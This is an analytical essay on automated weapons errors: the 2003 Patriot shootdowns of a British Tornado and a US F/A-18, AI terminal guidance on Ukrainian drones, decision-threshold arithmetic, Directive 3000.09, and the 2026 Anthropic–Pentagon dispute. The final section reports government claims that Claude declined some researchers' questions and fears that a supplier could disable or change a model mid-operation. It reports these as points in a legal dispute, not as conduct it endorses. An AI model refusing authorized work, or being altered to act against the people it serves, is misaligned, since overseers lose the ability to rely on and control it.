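Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, the nuclear-armed missile defence of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when the country would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic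 missile arrives too fast for an operator to manage every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

A missed engagement can also be deadly. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a fix, but nobody had treated it as urgent.

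Waiting for more data gives a friendly aircraft time to turn or slow down in a way that a missile would not, but it also lets a real missile come closer. A battery set up to engage every incoming missile therefore has to fire on some doubtful tracks, and a few of those will be friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew members instantly.

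The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado matched the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

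The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge. A friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should answer automatically, but the Tornado's did not. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The challenge used Mode 4, which is encrypted. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Loading them would have saved the Tornado only if its faulty equipment could still reply in Mode 1.

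The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the wider air traffic.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute and adds that, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure has better support, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing during a discussion of ballistic missiles. A crew with a minute can check the software's classification, but in ten seconds it can do little except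 accept it. Even with a minute, waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, since it was apparently heading for the crew's own radar.

### The order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

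On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and judged that it was itself the target, and the matching reports made everyone more confident.

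Hawley writes that the supposed missile was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the false track's location, it turned on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on White's aircraft.

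In the Post's version, by contrast, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining it. That fits Hawley's account of the order. A false track would also explain how the system confused an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Central Command did not explain. The false track is less certain, because Hawley's own 2007 report described the F/A-18 as misclassified.

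Holding fire by default was supposed to work like a second switch in series, but returning a launcher to ready status both prepared it and fired it. Putting the battery in semi-automatic mode first would have separated the two steps, though it would have slowed the response to a real missile. It also would not have corrected the false track. The tactical director's review relied on that same track, as the software did, and on a report from another battery, which was not independent confirmation if the same interference had affected both radars.

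### Nine missiles, two aircraft and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land.

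Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed. According to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), she pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriots could not handle Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought the task was still fairly demanding because the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

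Two of the eleven engagements by American batteries, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the loss rate was one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. The two percentages differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Even at a loss rate as low as one in 4,600 sorties, the batteries would have hit as many friendly aircraft as missiles.

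The rate was higher for aircraft that flew near a battery, since many of the 41,000 sorties presumably did not. But there were about 60 batteries, and several might detect the same aircraft, so the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings. With two million sightings and one wrongful firing per million, two aircraft would be expected to be shot down.

The same arithmetic makes an unanswered IFF challenge weak evidence that a target is hostile. If the equipment failed on one sortie in a thousand, about 41 friendly flights would have failed to answer during the war, compared with nine ballistic missiles.

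### What caused the losses

Central Command emphasized the Tornado's failed transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but it also listed the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, and the aircraft's route as contributory factors. A working transponder probably could not have saved White if the battery that fired on him was tracking a false target, because no aircraft was at that position to answer.

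Several of these weaknesses were already known. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley reports that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying objects. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and operators had not been warned about it in training.

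Operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment, and the general in charge of air defence training complained of an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley places much of the responsibility on the people who designed the system and set the training, because the crews did what the Army had taught them. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

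*Machine Failing* traces the cause further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors design a system to fixed requirements, and soldiers try it only after major changes have become too expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the losses as "normal accidents". On this theory, small failures in a complex system combine in ways that nobody can foresee, and if the parts affect each other too quickly for people to step in, an accident is eventually inevitable. The theory fits the loss of the F/A-18 fairly well, because interference, a new standby procedure and an ambiguous order combined to cause it. It fits the loss of the Tornado less well, because the misclassification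 and the unreliable IFF had both appeared in tests or exercises. Hawley uses the same term, but he thinks specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur, though not when. The Army could have corrected the known faults without foreseeing every possible accident.

### Whether a human veto was enough

According to Scharre, the battery that hit the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch and did. The rules let the crew fire at an anti-radiation missile but not at a British aircraft. The launch therefore had the required human approval but still violated "never". The F/A-18 case is worse, because the person who gave the order apparently did not mean to fire.

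A veto helps only if the operator can tell the software's mistakes from its correct classifications. Suppose the software flags nine real missiles and, wrongly, four friendly aircraft:

| Operator | Real missiles attacked | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 4 |
| Rejects half of all targets at random | 4.5 | 2 |
| Has separate information, rejects 95% of friendly aircraft and 5% of missiles | about 8.6 | 0.2 |

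The 2003 crews were close to the case in the first row of the table. They had little information from outside the system they were supposed to check, and their training discouraged them from doubting the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds.

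The Army board thought the tactical director should have stopped the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight. White's father said the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, so Hawley has the better argument. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorized it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule protected friendly aircraft mainly by giving up much of the defence against missiles. Luckily, the batteries did not need to shoot down any more ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

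Other remedies did not require crews to wait. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air defence systems. It also asked for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it.

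The Army revised the software and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It also tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, which would make firing decisions with more information than two people in a van could have. According to Hawley, false engagements like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of these changes. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

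The new centre resembled the combat information centres on Navy cruisers, but those centres have not reliably prevented such mistakes either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that Navy investigators blamed poor joint training and a lack of cohesion, and that people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

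Hawley would keep the automatic mode. If an enemy fired many ballistic missiles at once, operators who checked each one would be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through. The Defense Science Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but that it was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. A commander therefore has to judge which situation a battery is likely to face, and may have to change its settings during a war.

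## Attack drones that recognise targets with learned software

Programmers wrote the rules that Patriot used to classify objects, so the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado could examine those rules and conclude that they were too broad. Many of the attack drones that Ukraine uses against Russia rely instead on learned targeting. Engineers give a program many labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and other things, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it can usually tell them apart. The engineers can test the resulting program, but they can't find a rule about tanks in it to correct.

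Like Patriot, such a drone can miss a valid target or attack something that isn't one. But armies use these drones in far greater numbers, and often nobody can intervene in the last seconds of an attack.

### How jamming cut off the pilot

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, steers by live video from its camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, which a jammer blocks with noise. If the link fails close to the target, the pilot can't see or steer, and the drone will probably miss. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official said the hit rates of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

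Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a pilot, Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his unit could not have hit it without the onboard guidance.

In the terms of nuclear command, a piloted drone is under assertive control, because it becomes useless when an enemy cuts off the person in charge. Jamming one drone has the same effect as a decapitation attack would have on a missile force, but is far cheaper. Onboard recognition moves the drone towards delegative control, since the attack can continue after the link is lost.

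Armies can also protect the link. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, so the pilot keeps full control until impact. A Ukrainian pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common. For short flights, an army can sometimes avoid choosing between a drone that fails under jamming and one that finishes the attack alone, but a cable is hardly practical for a drone that flies 200 kilometres.

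Onboard guidance spread quickly. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 10,000 Ukrainian drones, roughly 0.5% of the total, could fly their final approach autonomously. It also cited an analyst's estimate that the military wanted half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance. According to the newsletter Trench Art, FPV drones received onboard guidance on a large scale in 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. One of these is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

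### What the software does and what the pilot does

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study, lists the software's main functions as perceiving the surroundings, recognising targets, navigating, and flying the last stretch to the target. Ukrainian companies sell the software as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone.

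On a typical flight, these functions operate in sequence. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the software can work out the drone's position from landmarks below, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. Near the target area, it may mark objects in the video that look like vehicles. The pilot chooses one, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it, with no further human action needed. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* puts this final phase at the last several hundred metres before impact.

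The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that these drones still depend on people. An operator generally has to identify the target, and someone has to adjust and retrain the software before it can work in new or complicated surroundings.

Varenikova (2026) reports that some systems can identify enemy vehicles autonomously and that some can single out soldiers. Ukrainian interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. With more autonomy, the interceptors could launch automatically once radar detected an attack.

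The Hornet is harder to classify. Janes describes its optical system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, but this doesn't establish whether a person approves each target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says it is very difficult to know what part the AI plays.

These drones fail differently depending on whether a pilot or the software chooses the target. If a pilot has chosen a truck, the software's main error is to shift its aim to something nearby. Software that searches for trucks by itself can attack anything in view that resembles one.

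### Hit rates, and the mistakes they hide

Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that an AI-guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remote-controlled one. A fourfold gain is possible only if the remote-controlled drones hit at most 25% of the time, since no drone can exceed 100%, and that is below the 30–50% that the official gave in 2024. The comparison may therefore involve heavier jamming or less experienced pilots, and it shouldn't be applied to every unit.

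The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $50 that is usually said to make a drone's success rate "up to" four times higher. That figure is best read as the maker's claim about favourable conditions. Even a much smaller gain would justify adding the module to a drone that costs several hundred dollars.

Users disagree too. Bohdan's unit tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Trench Art said more recently that AI guidance has largely solved jamming. Both may be right, since the software has improved quickly and a parked vehicle is an easier target than a moving one.

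Other numbers measure the scale of the campaign, not the accuracy of the drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April 2026, but strikes can increase without the drones becoming more accurate. Janes's figure of 10,000 Hornets is also a count of drones used, and it comes from a single source.

A drone's hit rate usually measures how often it strikes the object it aims at, not how often its software picks the wrong object. A strike on a decoy, a wreck or a farmer's truck can still count as a hit, so a weapon may have a high hit rate even if it often attacks the wrong things.

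Public figures for misidentification are much harder to find than figures for hits, and it isn't clear that anyone outside the Ukrainian forces and their suppliers has measured how often it happens. Even they would find it difficult. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses the video of the final approach, so the attacks that depend most on the software are also the hardest to check. A second drone may film the explosion, but someone still has to work out what was there before it.

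### Setting the decision threshold

Recognition software scores each object on how much it resembles a target, and treats the object as a target if the score is above a set value, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software identify more of the real targets, but also misidentify more other objects as targets.

Suppose one or more drones search an area containing 10 targets and 1,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks. At one setting, the software detects 95% of the targets and misidentifies 1% of the other objects as targets. The drones then attack 9.5 targets and 10 other objects on average, so more than half of the attacks are mistakes. At a stricter setting, the software detects 80% of the targets and misidentifies 0.1% of the other objects, so the drones attack 8 targets and 1 other object on average.

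The stricter setting misses 1.5 more targets and avoids 9 false engagements, so it is better if a false engagement is more than a sixth as bad as a miss. Most commanders would accept that it is, but they should also ask whether the drones should attack at all.

Suppose a false engagement costs ten times as much as a miss, and count each miss as 1. The last two rows of the table add a third, still stricter setting and a drone that never attacks:

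| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct engagements | False engagements | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 6 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Never attacks | none | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With these costs, the 80% setting is slightly worse than leaving the drones on the ground. The 60% setting is the best of the four, although it misses four targets in ten.

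A general rule explains this. The likelihood ratio of an object is the number of times more common its appearance is among targets than among other things. If a certain shape turns up in 50% of targets and 1% of other objects, its likelihood ratio is 50. Here there are 100 other objects for each target, so the odds that an object with this shape is a target are only 50 to 100. Weighing those odds by the cost of each mistake gives the rule. The drone should fire when

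likelihood ratio > (non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a miss).

In the example, the right-hand side is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The objects that pass the 80% setting have an average likelihood ratio of 800 (0.80 ÷ 0.001), which is below 1,000, so that setting does a little more harm than good. The average for the 60% setting is 6,000.

The software's score can differ greatly from the probability that an object is a target, because that probability also depends on how common targets are in the area. Suppose engineers trained the software on equal numbers of targets and other objects, and its scores were accurate for that collection. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In an area with 100 other objects for each target, an object with that score has only about a 16% chance of being a target (19 ÷ 119). The object would need a score of about 0.999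 to satisfy the rule.

The rule requires much less of the software when a pilot chooses the target. If the pilot has correctly picked out a tank and only five other objects are close enough for the software to confuse with it, the required likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 50. A program can therefore be accurate enough to finish a pilot's attack but far too inaccurate to search a district alone.

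Air defence can be easier still when few friendly aircraft are flying. If there are five Shaheds for every friendly aircraft, and losing a friendly aircraft counts as 100 times worse than missing a Shahed, an interceptor needs a ratio of only 20. In Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to 1, so the same weighting would have required a ratio above 400,000.

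Engineers can estimate the likelihood ratio, but commanders and governments have to decide how bad each error is relative to the other. A single weighting for all targets is also too crude. Hitting an empty shed by mistake wastes a drone, while hitting a bus may kill everyone on it, so a careful designer would demand much stronger evidence before an attack on anything that might be a bus.

### When the error rates change unnoticed

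The calculation assumes that the software performs in battle as it did in tests. An enemy has every reason to prevent this, and weather and scenery can do so without an enemy's help. Take the 80% setting again and leave the threshold alone:

| Change | Correct engagements | False engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| The enemy adds 20 decoys that pass as often as real targets | 8 | 17 |
| Camouflage halves the detection rate | 4 | 1 |
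| Unfamiliar terrain cuts detection to 60% and raises false alarms to 0.5% | 6 | 5 |

Attacking a decoy usually hurts nobody, but it uses up a drone. In the second row, only 8 of 25 engagements are against real targets, so a unit with nine drones would hit about three real targets on average, instead of the eight it would hit without decoys. The decoys cause false engagements directly, and they cause missed engagements by using up the drones.

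Software trained on pictures of summer fields may do badly in snow or in a ruined town, and the extra false engagements may involve civilians. Moving the threshold for attacking can't restore the old performance, because any reduction in false engagements means missing more real targets.

The pilot may get no warning of any of this, because the software still produces confident-looking scores and the threshold, say 0.999, does not change. Even someone who learned the outcome of every attack would need time to notice a change. If the false-alarm rate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, the drones would make an average of three false engagements in the area instead of one. But even at the old rate, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Testers face a similar problem. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they must run the software on about 3,000 varied objects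 without a single false alarm, and repeat the test for each new kind of terrain.

Errors that come from training also affect every drone with the same software. If the program has learned to classify a common type of tractor as an armoured vehicle, each drone will make that mistake wherever it encounters one. A second drone is a poor check on the first because two copies of the same program will nearly always classify the same tractor the same way, just as two W47 warheads with corroded safety wires could fail together. Requiring both drones to identify a target would cut false alarms from one in a thousand to one in a million only if their errors were independent.

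Flaws in shared software are easier to fix than flaws in shared hardware. Livermore had to replace the primary in each W47, whereas an army can send corrected software to all its drones. But it must first discover the tractor problem, and a hurried correction can introduce a new error in every drone at once.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Strong links can rely on incompatibility because their designers could choose an unlocking signal that no accident was likely to produce. The designer of a recogniser can't choose the signal, because the software has to respond to tanks as they happen to look. Other objects can look like tanks by chance or because the enemy built them that way, and the enemy can also change what its tanks look like.

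If a decoy and a tank look the same to every sensor on the drone, no recognition threshold can separate them, and using more such drones can't either. A network of switches has the same limit, because it helps only if each switch behaves differently with a command than without one.

Designers can still use incompatibility elsewhere in the weapon. They can require a coded signal from the operator before the warhead arms, or program the drone not to attack vehicles that carry a friendly beacon. Limits on where and how long a drone may search also work without target recognition, and they reduce the number of non-targets it can encounter. None of these measures identifies an enemy, because enemies won't carry a beacon that marks them as targets.

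Authorization is also less specific for a searching drone than for a nuclear weapon. A president who orders a nuclear strike approves particular targets in a single act. An operator who sends out a searching drone approves a class of objects, such as tanks within a certain area, without knowing how many there are or what else is there. Whether an attack was authorized then depends on whether the software classified the object correctly. An error can lead the drone to attack something outside a valid order, which is a different failure from a warhead that receives a valid order and can't fire.

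That makes the drone's instructions resemble Eisenhower's predelegation more than a launch order. His commanders also had permission to fire in a class of events, and McNamara feared that one of them would mistake an accident for an attack. A commander might notice something odd and try the telephone again, but a drone cut off by jamming has only its sensors and software to rely on.

Other differences make the problem easier for drones than for nuclear weapons. A false engagement can be a tragedy, but it does far less harm than a nuclear detonation, so drones don't need to meet a standard of one failure in a billion. An army can tolerate some errors, learn from them and change its software, whereas a nuclear force has to avoid even the first accident. This argument weakens as armies use more drones. If an army launched a million searching drones and 1% attacked the wrong thing, there would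 be 10,000 false engagements.

People make mistakes too. A tired pilot watching a flickering picture may confuse a tractor with an armoured vehicle, and the Patriot crews approved attacks on friendly aircraft. The software should be compared with the pilots who would otherwise do the job in the same conditions, which requires knowing both error rates. One possible advantage of using pilots is that they may make different mistakes from one another, while copies of a program all make the same ones.

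Better equipment can also reduce both errors at once. Suppose a drone has an ordinary camera and a heat sensor, each with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, and attacks only if both indicate a target. If their errors are independent, the combination detects about 90% of targets and gives false alarms on 0.01% of other objects. In the example, that means 9 correct engagements and 0.1 false ones, far better than any setting of the single sensor in the table above. But an enemy can fool both sensors by putting a heater in the decoy. The improvement lasts only until the enemy adapts, a problem that doesn't arise when a strong link protects a nuclear weapon against a fuel fire.

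### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012. It applies to weapons that the American military develops or uses, and the US Army often trains with the Hornet. It does not govern Ukraine's forces. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

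The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) states both halves of the dilemma modestly. On the "always" side, testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapons will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. On the "never" side, designers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an unintended engagement as force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, and lists decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure.

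These requirements include no numerical limits comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit for nuclear weapons. Instead, the Department has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. That is defensible, because an error rate that is acceptable for an interceptor over an empty sea would be reckless over a city. But an outsider who reads the directive can't tell how many false engagements the Department would accept.

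The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't obtain that input, so it must break off if it can't stay within those limits. If it can stay within them, the directive apparently allows it to continue.

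Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and engage objects, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption, although its history suggests that defensive weapons can still fire at the wrong target.

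A drone that only finishes a pilot's attack would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, but it would need one if an update let it search for targets by itself. The Department also requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. This rule is a sensible response to changing error rates, but it will be hard to apply. In a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks, almost any retraining might qualify, and a review by three of the Department's most senior officials each time would leave the drones with outdated software. The Department could avoid these delays by deciding that a change isn't substantial, but it could also use that discretion to skip reviews it should hold.

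In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision. President Donald Trump ordered another on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year as AI systems changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and criticised officials and commentators for using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text was probably still in force.

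Other parts of the Department were moving faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said that for now the Department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. The command should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

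Some evidence suggests that the Department does not always follow its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Department's principles for responsible AI. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring after deployment is the main way to notice that error rates have changed, so projects that begin without a plan for it risk missing those changes.

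### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract to put its Claude models on the Department's classified networks. Claude is a general-purpose model that works mainly with text, unlike the small recognition programs on Ukrainian drones. The two sides then fell out because the Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

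Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. According to *Automized Killings*, an article in the student magazine Her Campus, the company said that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American soldiers. It had offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that the company also said its exceptions had not affected any government mission.

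The Department replied that a supplier had no right to restrict the lawful use of a critical capability, because that would put the supplier in the chain of command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. On 3 March 2026 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* describes a court filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during an operation if the company thought the military was crossing Anthropic's red lines.

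Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability, but they feared different failures. Anthropic warned of weapons that would attack when they shouldn't, and the Department warned of a system that would refuse to work when ordered. One danger can be real without reducing the other.

The Department's worry resembles the services' old objection to coded locks, that somebody far away could leave a crew with a weapon that would not fire. Unlike a president who withholds a code, a company that disables a model has no legal authority to do so. But the government's remedy went further than the problem required. The military could hold its own fixed copy of a model, which no supplier could change during an operation. The copy would still have any refusals built in by training, but thorough testing should find many of them, and the Department could buy a different model for tasks that Claude refused.

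Anthropic's claim is plausible, but whether a system is "not reliable enough" depends on the task. The threshold rule gives very different results for an interceptor in an empty sky and a drone searching a town, yet a ban on all fully autonomous weapons treats them alike. But a supplier that cannot see how the military will use its model has little way to distinguish such cases, so a broad exception is easier to understand. The exception also restricted the Department little in the short run, if the official who denied that the Department's AI selected targets by itself was right.

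The courts have disagreed about the designation. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that in August a federal district judge called it retaliation and found it unlawful under one of the two statutes the government had used. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority read this statute as not requiring the supplier to have a hostile motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

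Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even a final judgment is unlikely to settle how reliable a weapon must be before it may choose its own targets,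 since the case depends on procurement law and the company's constitutional rights.
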